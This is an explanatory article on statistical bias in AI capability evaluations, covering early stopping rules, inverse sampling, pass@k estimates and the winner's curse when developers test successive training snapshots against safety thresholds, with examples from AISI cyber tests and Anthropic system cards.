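A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible pass rate seems before the test. Updating the prior with the test results gives the posterior. A 97% credible interval contains 97% of the posterior probability, so anyone who accepts the prior can say there is a 97% chance that the true pass rate lies inside it. The percentage for a confidence interval instead describes how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate if the test were repeated many times.

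As Pilditch explains, optstop applies its rule at two levels. It stops repeating a single task once the credible interval for that task is narrow enough. It stops testing a whole group of tasks, usually one model on one benchmark, once the interval for the group's average is narrow enough, and skips whatever is left. A fallback rule ends testing when the interval has practically stopped shrinking. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

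The group average comes from a hierarchical model, which treats the tasks as related. If an AI model passes a task twice in two attempts, its true pass rate on that task probably isn't 100%, so the estimate moves toward the group average. With ten attempts, the estimate would move less. This shrinkage helps because early stopping leaves some tasks with far fewer attempts than others.

### The validation

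Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, a 0–10 rubric and a continuous scale) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The software ran in "shadow mode", completing every trial and recording where it would have stopped. With a target width of five points, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials.

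Pilditch compared each task's average score over the full run with its average up to the stopping point. Pooled across the nine settings, the full-run average was 0.0003 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003, so there was no sign that stopping inflated the scores.

Three of the settings were undecided on their own, because their intervals extended beyond the differences Pilditch had chosen to treat as negligible:

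| Setting | Full run minus stopped run | 94% interval | Negligible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, low performance | +0.7 points | −1.0 to +2.5 | ±2 points |
| Pass/fail, middling performance | −1.1 points | −2.9 to +0.7 | ±2 points |
| Rubric, high performance | −0.059 on the 0–10 scale | −0.114 to −0.001 | ±0.10 |

In the rubric setting, optstop was tracking the most common score, so it could stop before the average was precise. Pilditch thinks the pooled analysis resolves all three. But pooling gives more weight to the more precise settings, and the three pass/fail settings together get only about 5% of the weight. The pooled figure is therefore weaker evidence about dangerous-capability tests, many of which are pass/fail.

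The comparison also covers only tasks the stopped run had reached. In the high-performing continuous setting, optstop would have stopped after trying 100 of the 200 tasks. On those 100, the stopped and full runs' scores differed by 0.3 points, but the full run's score on all 200 tasks differed from the stopped run's score by 2.2 points. Most of that gap must come from the tasks the stopped run never reached.

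In a separate simulation with known true rates, intervals that should have contained the true average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, away from the extremes. Early stopping wasn't the cause, because these simulated tests had fixed sizes. A likelier cause is that the interval describes the average on the tasks in the test, while the simulation compared it with the average for the wider population of tasks they came from. With the settings Pilditch used, the random choice of tasks added as much variance as randomness in the answers. An interval that allows for only half the variance would contain the true average about 82% of the time, which is close to what he found.

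### A rule that barely depends on the score

For independent pass/fail tasks, the number needed to reach a given width is roughly:

tasks needed = (2z / width)² × p(1 − p)

Here p is the pass rate and z is 2.17 for a 97% interval. The score affects the stopping time only through p(1 − p), which changes very little near 50%. If a model with a true pass rate of 50% has a lucky run and scores 52%, the test ends three tasks sooner, at 1,881 instead of 1,884. Under a threshold rule, the same luck could end the test hundreds of tasks sooner.

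The link is stronger near 0% and 100%, because p(1 − p) falls quickly there. If a model with a true success rate of 95% gets lucky, its results vary less, so the evaluation reaches the target width sooner and stops while the score is too high. Substituting the formula above into Shin and colleagues' expression gives a bias of roughly (2p − 1) divided by the number of tasks.

| True pass rate | Tasks needed for a five-point interval | Approximate overall bias |
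|---|---|---|
| 5% | 358 | −0.25 points |
| 30% | 1,582 | −0.03 points |
| 50% | 1,884 | none |
| 90% | 678 | +0.12 points |
| 95% | 358 | +0.25 points |

The bias pushes scores away from 50%. It is far smaller than the three-point bias the twenty-task test can produce, partly because the precision rule requires so much data.

*Optional stopping in data collection* (2013), a blog post, compares four stopping rules on simulated coin flips. The first stops when a conventional test gives a significant result, and the second when a Bayesian test favours one hypothesis strongly enough. The third stops when the credible interval lies entirely inside or entirely outside the range from 45% to 55%, and the fourth when the interval is less than eight percentage points wide. When the coin's true rate of heads was 65%, the first three rules overestimated it and the fourth did not. Two of those three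 were Bayesian, so the difference came from the choice of stopping rule rather than from the use of Bayesian methods.

The post concedes that people could cheat by flipping until they liked the answer, then claiming that the interval's width at that moment had been their target all along. A developer using a precision rule should therefore record the target before testing.

Estimating a score precisely also takes more questions than deciding whether it is above a threshold. A hundred virology questions would probably have been enough to show that GPT-6 Astra was above the 31% threshold. A five-point interval for a wider set of such questions would take nearly 1,900, and the test has only 322. The middling pass/fail setting in Pilditch's validation needed only 815 trials, probably because repeated attempts at one task vary less than attempts at different tasks. A tester can get by with fewer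 trials in this way only when estimating the average on a fixed list of tasks.

### When successes are rare

A narrow interval can be misleading if the model almost always fails. A simplified version of optstop might assume independent tasks and a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. It would stop after 68 failures in a row, because the 97% interval then runs from zero to just under 5%. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, about half of its tests would end this way, without a single success.

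AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that one rare success "can be the whole point of the test". When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. The simplified version would then need 348 straight failures before stopping, which a model that succeeds 1% of the time produces only about 3% of the time.

Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without it, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, testing continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. But the experiment applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, whereas the published tool's default is 1%. At that default, the safeguard would not have applied to the early estimate of 2.7%, so the tool might well have stopped at 120 trials anyway. The nine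 main settings don't show whether the default works for success rates this low, since the lowest score among them was about 5%.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Pilditch justifies the Bayesian approach partly by the Stopping Rule Principle. In *The Likelihood Principle* (1988), Berger and Wolpert state informally that the reason for ending an experiment should be irrelevant to what its data show. They trace the principle to the statistician George Barnard, who in the 1940s didn't want an experimenter's intentions to affect the conclusions.

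Suppose a model passes seven of ten tasks in a particular order. If its true pass rate is p, the probability of that sequence is p⁷(1 − p)³, whether the tester always planned to give ten tasks or looked after ten and stopped because there were seven passes. The stopping rule determines which sequences can end a test, but it doesn't change the probability of the observed sequence for any given p, so the same prior leads to the same posterior.

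With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 66.7%, and the 95% credible interval runs from 39% to 89%. Neither depends on whether the tester stopped at a boundary, finished the planned test or ran out of money.

The result of a conventional significance test, by contrast, depends on when the researcher planned to stop. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, gives the example of a biologist who catches twelve fruit flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and asks whether the two colours are equally common. If she planned to catch twelve flies, the p-value is about 0.07. If she planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly, it is about 0.03, which would count as significant in most journals. Berger and Wolpert describe a scientist who can't find out whether his result is significant until he learns whether his grant was renewed,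 because he would have collected more data if it had been.

One of their examples is the rule from the coin-tossing case, which makes the plain average too high by ½p(1 − p). They acknowledge that someone could use this rule to make a rate look larger than it is, which is awkward for the principle.

Fletcher rejects the principle because it requires everyone to treat a result as if it came from an ordinary experiment, even when the experimenter chose a stopping rule that made strong support for a false hypothesis very likely. He argues that evidence should depend at least partly on how reliably an experiment separates true hypotheses from false ones, which defenders of the principle have to deny.

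### Right on average, but over which models?

We can test both sides on the twenty-task evaluation. For runs that stop early, the table shows the average naive estimate and the average posterior mean with a uniform prior.

| True pass rate | Naive estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 73.9% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 78.6% | 73.9% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Models spread evenly from 0% to 100% (average of those stopped: 79.2%) | 85.0% | 79.2% |

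In the last row, where models are spread evenly over all pass rates, the posterior mean is exactly right on average. Most of the models that stop early are strong, and the estimate comes down by the right amount. But the errors cancel only across the whole population of models. After an early stop, the posterior mean is still 20 points too high for a model with a fixed pass rate of 50%, and six points too low for a model with a rate of 90%.

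Harrell (2017) shows the same thing on a larger scale. He simulated 50,000 clinical trials, drawing each treatment's true effect from the prior. He checked the data after every patient and stopped 20,393 trials early because the treatment seemed to work. In those trials, the average posterior probability of a benefit was 96.1%, and 96.0% of the treatments helped. The plain average overestimated the effect, but the posterior mean did not. Harrell notes that the result holds for any prior, provided the true effects are drawn from that same prior.

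That condition is the guarantee's weak point. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), de Heide and Grünwald argue that most people use a default prior because it is convenient and wouldn't bet on it. The guarantee is then an average over a population they don't believe in. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) likewise says it would be better to have a guarantee that covers a range of possible true values without averaging over a doubtful prior.

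A wrong prior can bias an estimate more when testing stops early, because there is less data to correct it. Suppose most models are bad at a task, and their abilities are spread according to a prior equivalent to two passes in ten earlier tasks. Among models from this population that pass seven of ten tasks, the average true rate is (7 + 2) / (10 + 10), or 45%. A tester with a uniform prior would report 66.7%, almost 22 points too high. After 14 passes in twenty tasks, the correct prior would give 53% and the uniform prior 68%, a gap of 15 points.

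The uniform prior does better with the earlier equal mix of models that pass 30%, 50% and 70% of tasks. It cuts the average overestimate after an early stop from about 12 points to just under 8.

Setting the prior from older models' scores is risky when capabilities are rising quickly. If a new model with a true rate of 70% passed seven of ten tasks, the sceptical prior would give an estimate of 45%. For a safety team, that is probably a worse mistake than reporting 70% for a model whose true rate is 60%.

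optstop's default prior for a group is centred on 50% and puts about 95% of its probability between 5% and 95%. Pilditch estimates that 10 to 20 tasks are usually enough to override a poor choice. That is little comfort for a ten-task test, but it matters much less when testing continues until the interval is only five points wide. He also acknowledges that the principle doesn't strictly cover the estimates for single tasks, because optstop adjusts their prior using the results themselves. He relies on it only for the group estimates.

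Even a well-chosen prior doesn't help if the analysis leaves out something that changes during the test. Gelman (2014) points out that a Bayesian can ignore a data-dependent stopping rule only if the analysis allows for change over time. In an AI evaluation, the tasks might get harder as the test goes on, or the company might update the model halfway through. Shuffling the tasks deals only with the first problem.

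## Stopping at the first success on a rarely solved task

When successes are very rare, optstop keeps testing for longer, since a single success may be what the tester is looking for. If the tester only wants to know whether the model can do one hard task, it is simpler to repeat the task until the model succeeds.

Suppose testing stops at the first success, which comes on the twentieth attempt. The naive estimate of the success rate is one in 20, or 5%. Estimates made this way are too high on average, and several times too high when success is rare.

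### One divided by the number of attempts

Let p be the chance of success on each attempt, and assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. The first success comes on attempt n with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because n − 1 failures have to come before it. The tester then reports 1/n, so the average report is:

p × 1 + p(1 − p) × ½ + p(1 − p)² × ⅓ + … = −(p / (1 − p)) × ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm.

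| True rate | Average number of attempts | Average report | Average report ÷ true rate | Median report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 51.6% | 1.7 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 25.6% | 2.6 | 14.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.69% | 6.9 | 0.14% |

Most of the overestimate comes from lucky early successes. If the true success rate is 10%, one test in ten stops after the first attempt with a measured rate of 100%, and these tests alone add ten percentage points to the average. The median measured rate is much closer to the true rate.

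When a tester stops at the first success, the number of attempts made is an unbiased estimate of the average number needed, which is 1/p if each attempt succeeds with probability p. Bias appears only when the tester converts that number into a success rate.

### Waiting for more successes

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane described a related problem in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945). His example was counting 1,000 blood cells to find out how common one type is. An estimate of 20% would have a standard error of 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes need, but an estimate of 1% would have a standard error of 0.31 points, which he considered too imprecise to distinguish it from 2%. Someone who doesn't know the rate can't tell beforehand how many cells to count.

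Haldane's solution, now called inverse sampling, is to continue until a fixed number of successes, r, has appeared. If the last success comes on attempt n, the naive estimate of the success rate is r/n. Haldane proved in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945) that (r − 1)/(n − 1) is unbiased.

Suppose a tester decides to stop after three successes, and they come on attempts 4, 15 and 21. The naive estimate is 3/21, or 14.3%, while Haldane's is 2/20, or 10%. The final attempt of such a test is always a success, so his formula uses the success rate in only the attempts before it. His approximate formula for the variance gives a standard error of 7.8 percentage points.

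The next table keeps the true rate at 10% and changes the number of successes required.

| Successes required | Average number of attempts | Average naive estimate | Typical error of Haldane's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16.5% | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 30 | 13.9% | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 50 | 12.1% | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 11.0% | 3.3 points |

The tester can choose r without knowing the rate. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo, 2010) gives a formula showing that the average error of Haldane's estimate is always less than 55% of the true rate with three successes, and less than 27% with ten. The number of attempts is unpredictable, though, and ten successes at a rate of 1% take 1,000 attempts on average.

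For rare abilities, relative errors can matter more than errors in percentage points. If the true rate is 1%, estimates of 1.9% and 0.1% are both off by 0.9 points, but as Mendo points out, the first is about double the true rate and the second is a tenth of it. A safety team would probably worry more about the underestimate.

### Why one success isn't enough

With r = 1, Haldane's formula gives 0/0 if the first attempt succeeds and zero otherwise. No cleverer formula gets around this. Call the estimate g(n) when the first success comes on attempt n. For its average to equal p, this must hold:

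p × [g(1) + g(2)(1 − p) + g(3)(1 − p)² + …] = p

The bracket therefore has to equal 1 for every possible p, which requires g(1) to be 1 and all the other values to be zero. So the only unbiased estimate is 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% if it doesn't. After a success on attempt 20, the tester would have to report a success rate of 0% for a task the model has just solved. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) explains a general formula, published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1959, that gives the same answer.

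An interval is more useful than a single estimate. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reviews several kinds of interval for inverse sampling. After a first success on attempt 20, an exact 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 17.6%, so the upper limit is more than a hundred times the lower. If the tester needs a single number, the median-unbiased estimate is about 3.5%, the success rate at which half of all tests would end by attempt 20. A uniform prior gives a Bayesian estimate of 9.1%, higher than the naive 5%, but that prior is a poor choice for a task that models rarely solve.

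Haldane's problem with r = 1 disappears when there are many tasks. Averaging the 100%-or-0% estimate over a hundred tasks gives the share of them that the model solved on its first attempt, which is a good measure.

Pooling, which removed the bias in the twenty-task test, can badly underestimate the average success rate here. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on half the tasks and 2% of the time on the others, for a true average of 26%. If the tester repeats every task until the first success, an easy task takes two attempts on average and a hard one takes 50. The pooled rate is two successes in 52 attempts, or 3.8%, because nearly all the attempts are on hard tasks. Averaging the naive estimates gives 38.6%, which is too high. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt averages 26%, which matches the true rate.

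### Counting the paths to each ending

Few testers would let a model keep failing indefinitely, so realistic tests cap the number of attempts. In 1946 the statisticians Girshick, Mosteller and Savage published a method that requires only counting and also works for capped tests and many other stopping rules for pass-or-fail attempts.

Suppose a tester stops at the second success or after five attempts, whichever comes first. Each cell below covers every order of successes and failures that leads to it. "1 of 3" means that one of the three possible orders begins with a success.

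| | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 4 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | | 1 of 1, stop | 1 of 2, stop | 1 of 3, stop | 1 of 4, stop |
| 1 success | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5, stop |
| 0 successes | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1, stop |

To fill in each cell after the first column, the tester adds the numbers directly to its left and diagonally below to its left, ignoring any cell where the test has already stopped. The fraction in the final cell is the estimate. If the second success comes on attempt 4, the estimate is 1/3, or 33.3%, compared with a naive estimate of 50%.

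This works because every order that leads to the same cell has the same probability. Two successes and two failures have probability p²(1 − p)² in any order, so the three orders that give "1 of 3" are equally likely whatever p is. The fraction is therefore the chance that the first attempt succeeded, given how the test ended. The first attempt succeeds with probability p, so the average of these fractions over all tests is p. The UMVUE for the twenty-task test comes from the same argument.

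For this kind of capped test, the path-counting method gives Haldane's estimate if the model reaches the required number of successes and the plain success rate if it runs out of attempts. In the five-attempt example with a true rate of 50%, the path-counting estimate averages 50%, while the plain success rate averages 59.2%.

Capping the number of attempts doesn't help a tester who stops at the first success. If that success comes on attempt 20, the only possible order of results begins with a failure, so the unbiased estimate is still 0%. Suppose the cap is ten attempts and the true rate is 10%. About 35% of tests will end without a success. If testers publish only the other 65%, the naive estimates that readers see will average 36.1%. Including the failed tests as zeros lowers the average to 23.5%.

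### Can it, how often, and in how many tries?

A genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, whether the tester planned to stop at the first success or continue for a thousand attempts. GPT-6 Astra's working browser attack is evidence of this kind.

Repeating a task until an attempt passes can also turn up a grading mistake. Suppose the model can't do the task at all, but the automatic grader wrongly passes one failure in a thousand. A tester who allows up to 500 attempts will record a false success in about 39% of tests. Someone should check the successful attempt before treating it as proof that the model can do the task.

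Failing to find a success is weaker evidence than finding one. After ten failures in a row, a success rate as high as 26% is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.

A claim about how often the model succeeds needs the corrections above. A third kind of claim is about pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ when each attempt has the same chance p of success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

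Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021, in their paper on OpenAI's coding model Codex. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, they generate n independent answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. The estimate is unbiased when n is fixed, but not when the tester stops at the first success. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, its real pass@5 is 41.0%, but with this stopping rule the formula would give 67.2% on average, if a success in fewer than five attempts is counted as 100%.

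Stopping after a success is harmless, however, if the tester planned five attempts and wants only pass@5, because the remaining attempts couldn't change the result. The tester should then record whether the model succeeded within five attempts on each task and average that over the tasks. ExploitBench's scoring works much like this.

Extending the result to more attempts requires further assumptions. The mathematician Tamás Lengyel cites a proof by Kolmogorov that n attempts allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less. The formula for pass@100 has degree 100, so ten attempts at one task can't give an unbiased estimate of it. The assumptions matter most for hard tasks, where success rates can be extremely small, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

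### Three successes in ten attempts

AISI kept running attempts after the first success when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The task, The Last Ones, was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model is "at least capable" of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. The claim is about what the model can do at all, so the number of attempts doesn't affect it. However, it depends on the realism of the simulation, which AISI cautions had no active defenders.

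The 30% success rate is much less certain, with an exact 95% interval from 6.7% to 65.2%. This interval assumes that AISI fixed the number of attempts in advance. AISI didn't say so in its post, but two other models also had ten full-length attempts, so it probably planned on ten. If AISI had instead stopped at the third success, Haldane's estimate would be 2/9, or 22.2%, with an interval from 6.7% to 60.0%. If it had stopped at the first success, a model with a true rate of 30% would have scored 51.6% on average.

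These ten attempts also give very different figures depending on the claim being made. Chen's formula gives a 53.3% chance of at least one success in two attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses the chance that every attempt succeeds, which would be 6.7% for two attempts.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the older version. This improvement could easily be luck, because two equally good versions would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, so this result is better evidence of progress, although it doesn't prove that the older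 version couldn't complete it.

By December the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved a harder simulation in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports successes in 12 out of 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. This suggests AISI planned twelve runs for each.

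If it had, the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra runs from 73.5% to 100%. Stopping after one success would also have given a score of 100%, but with an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to EconoTimes, so a dozen runs at that price would cost about $2,000. If a model succeeded only 1% of the time, running it until its first success would cost about $17,000 on average, and running it until its third about $50,000.

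## Claude Opus 4 and repeated testing during training: the first snapshot over the line

A developer can test a series of snapshots, or checkpoints, as a model changes during training, then stop at the first one that scores above the threshold and report that score. Luck can inflate the score even if the developer ran every task and every attempt in each test.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4

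Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, alongside a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. According to the models' *System Card* (2025), Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidates. It generally repeated every test on every snapshot.

Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic took what it called a conservative approach and compiled every snapshot's scores into one report for its chief executive, its board and the others involved in the decision. It also considered the trend during training. But most of its published results come from the final model, so outsiders mostly can't compare the snapshots.

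The main question was whether Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required them for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below the threshold but a high score doesn't show that it is above. "Rule-in" tests are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and they are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people.

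In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out a crossing. That was reasonable, because the groups were small and both averages had a margin of 13 points. The plausible range for the ratio extends well above 2.8, whether that margin is the spread among participants or a 95% interval.

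Two automated virology tasks had a rule-out line at 50% and a rule-in line at 80%, and scores in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on the other, counting success within five attempts. The 72% is also the highest score of any snapshot Anthropic tested.

Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but couldn't rule out that further testing would show it had. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action".

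Anthropic had the results of each test before it decided, so this decision didn't cut a task set short as the twenty-task test does. It did leave unfinished a larger programme of tests that might have settled whether the model had crossed the threshold, but finding that it had would no longer have changed the safeguards. Selection can still occur at this level if the developer stops investigating after a lucky result close to the threshold.

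### Snapshots and thresholds in 2026

As of September 2026, Anthropic still tested several snapshots and published mostly final-model results. It described this practice in April in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and again in September in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. In the September card, Anthropic says it bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. That description doesn't include the 2025 practice of compiling every score from any snapshot.

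Anthropic took several of the scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because safety-trained models tend to refuse questions about known biological weapons, which makes them look less capable. Choosing a snapshot because it refuses less doesn't select for lucky scores, although an earlier snapshot may be weaker than the final one.

Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had passed the threshold for helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it treats its strongest models as if they had. It also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, similarly recommends that the industry make strong arguments that a model is safe instead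 of assigning each model a fixed safety level.

Anthropic doesn't always declare that a model has crossed a threshold when it scores high. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for meeting legal requirements, defines two tiers of harmful manipulation ability. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships with its targets and change their beliefs over time. Anthropic tests for this by having a helpful-only model run several-week campaigns on simulated social media.

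Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts at each scenario at the highest difficulty. Its median score was 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to suppress votes and 28.5 for one to inflame social divisions. Because these are medians, one lucky attempt couldn't have produced them. The earlier model Opus 5 had scored 23.5 and 26.0, which Anthropic considered well below the ability to run an autonomous operation.

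Mythos 5.1 scored within the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The model came close to the test's maximum score, and its targets were users simulated by Claude, not people. Repeating the test would make the score more precise but would not solve either problem. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test. With Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic responded to an unresolved question by moving the model to a higher safety level.

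### A first crossing when the true scores are known

Nobody knows the true scores of Anthropic's snapshots, so an invented example is more useful for calculating the error. Suppose four successive snapshots have true scores of 40, 44, 48 and 52, and the threshold is 50. Each measured score is normally distributed around the true score with a standard error of 5, independently of the others. The developer declares a crossing at the first snapshot that measures at or above the threshold.

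| Snapshot | True score | Chance of scoring at least 50 | Chance of being the first to do so | Average report if first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 51.9 (+11.9) |
| 2 | 44 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 52.4 (+8.4) |
| 3 | 48 | 34.5% | 29.8% | 53.3 (+5.3) |
| 4 | 52 | 65.5% | 37.1% | 54.8 (+2.8) |

The chance that the developer declares a crossing while the true score is still below 50 is the sum of the first three entries in the fourth column, or 43%. In 20% of cases, no snapshot has scored 50 by the end. The last column comes from this formula, where t is the true score and a is (50 − t)/5:

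average report = t + 5 × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

As before, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left.

The true scores in the table span 12 points, but the average reported scores span only three. A first-crossing score is therefore a poor measure of how capable the snapshot is, because it depends mostly on where the developer set the threshold.

More frequent testing makes the first high score less trustworthy, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. If the developer also tests snapshots with true scores of 42 and 46, the chance of declaring a crossing too early rises from 43% to 58%. Frequent testing is still usually safer, since it leaves less time for a dangerous ability to go unnoticed.

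Real snapshots usually take the same tasks, so they share some of their luck. A set of tasks that happens to suit the model will raise every snapshot's score. If all the luck were shared, the chance of an early declaration would be 34%, the same as for the third snapshot alone. In a real test, the chance would probably be between 34% and 43%.

The corrections for MUSEC, the cannabis-extract trial, don't carry over directly because they assume that every batch of data measures the same treatment effect. The true score changes between snapshots, so a lower score later could mean that the earlier one was lucky or that the model got worse at the task.

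### What happens to the date and the trend

Suppose the developer saves one snapshot a month. The true score rises by four points a month and reaches 50 halfway between the third and fourth snapshots. The declared date is half a month early if the third snapshot is the first to score 50, and a month and a half early if the second is.

The error grows when someone uses the scores to forecast. If the developer stops at the third snapshot, the three scores average 39.7, 42.9 and 53.3 respectively. The first two are slightly too low because a higher score would have ended the testing sooner. A straight line fitted to these averages rises by 6.8 points a month instead of the true four, and reaches 50 at month 2.7. If a more serious threshold is at 70, the line reaches it at month 5.6, almost three months before the true score does.

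If the developer tests all four snapshots regardless of their scores and fits a line to all the results, the estimated slope will be correct on average. The developer can still add safeguards when a snapshot first crosses the threshold, as long as it also tests the remaining snapshots.

Errors in the slope matter for one of Anthropic's own thresholds, under which AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if overall AI capabilities improve at twice the previous rate and automation of research is plausibly a major cause. In the invented case, luck and early stopping alone make progress look 1.7 times as fast as it is. But the threshold is based on aggregate capabilities, which should be less noisy than one test, and on previous progress over at least three generations of models.

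Mythos Preview improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### The highest score of several

A developer that tests every snapshot avoids stopping at the first crossing, but may be tempted to report the highest score, which also tends to be too high (the winner's curse). If five snapshots have the same true score and independent errors, the highest measured score averages 1.16 standard errors above the true score, or 5.8 points if the standard error is 5 points. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors with two snapshots and 1.54 with ten.

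The highest measured score overstates ability by less when the snapshots' true scores differ. With true scores of 40, 44, 48 and 52, the highest measured score averages 53.5, which is 1.5 points above the strongest snapshot's true score. It comes from the strongest snapshot 65% of the time, and on average it is 3.3 points above the true score of the snapshot that produced it.

Switching to the highest score doesn't reduce false alarms. The highest of four scores reaches 50 exactly when at least one snapshot does, so by the fourth snapshot both rules have raised the alarm in the same 80% of cases. Compiling every score helps because decision-makers can see whether one high result stands alone or fits a pattern.

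The share of the top snapshot's lead that is real depends on how much the snapshots' true scores vary compared with the noise in the test. Suppose the true scores vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the test's standard error. The highest of five measured scores will then average 8.2 points above the common average, and half of that lead will be due to noise.

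Even a change in the test's software can change which model someone would pick as the best. Anthropic recently updated its version of SecureBio's virology questions. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, but they scored 55% and 59% on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

Scoring a model on its best attempt at each question is a separate matter, because it can be a deliberate choice about what to measure. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45% but scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker wouldn't be able to tell which answers were right. If attackers could check the answers, the higher figure would be more relevant.

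The 72% virology score for Opus 4 counts success within five attempts, which is a choice about what to measure. But it is also the highest result across snapshots, and picking the highest probably adds some luck. Nobody can estimate how much without the other snapshots' scores.

### Correcting the winner's curse

Researchers have developed corrections for the winner's curse in ordinary benchmarks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, study leaderboards, where many models take the same test and the top score gets the attention. Their method uses the existing results to imitate the selection of a winner:

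1. Draw a random sample of the tasks, with repeats allowed, and rank the models on it.
2. Subtract the winner's score on all the tasks from its score on the sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Scale the average down to allow for the smaller samples, and subtract it from the top score on the leaderboard.

For a benchmark with 500 tasks, each sample has 268. Samples as large as the benchmark wouldn't work reliably when the leading models are nearly tied, which is also when the winner's curse is worst.

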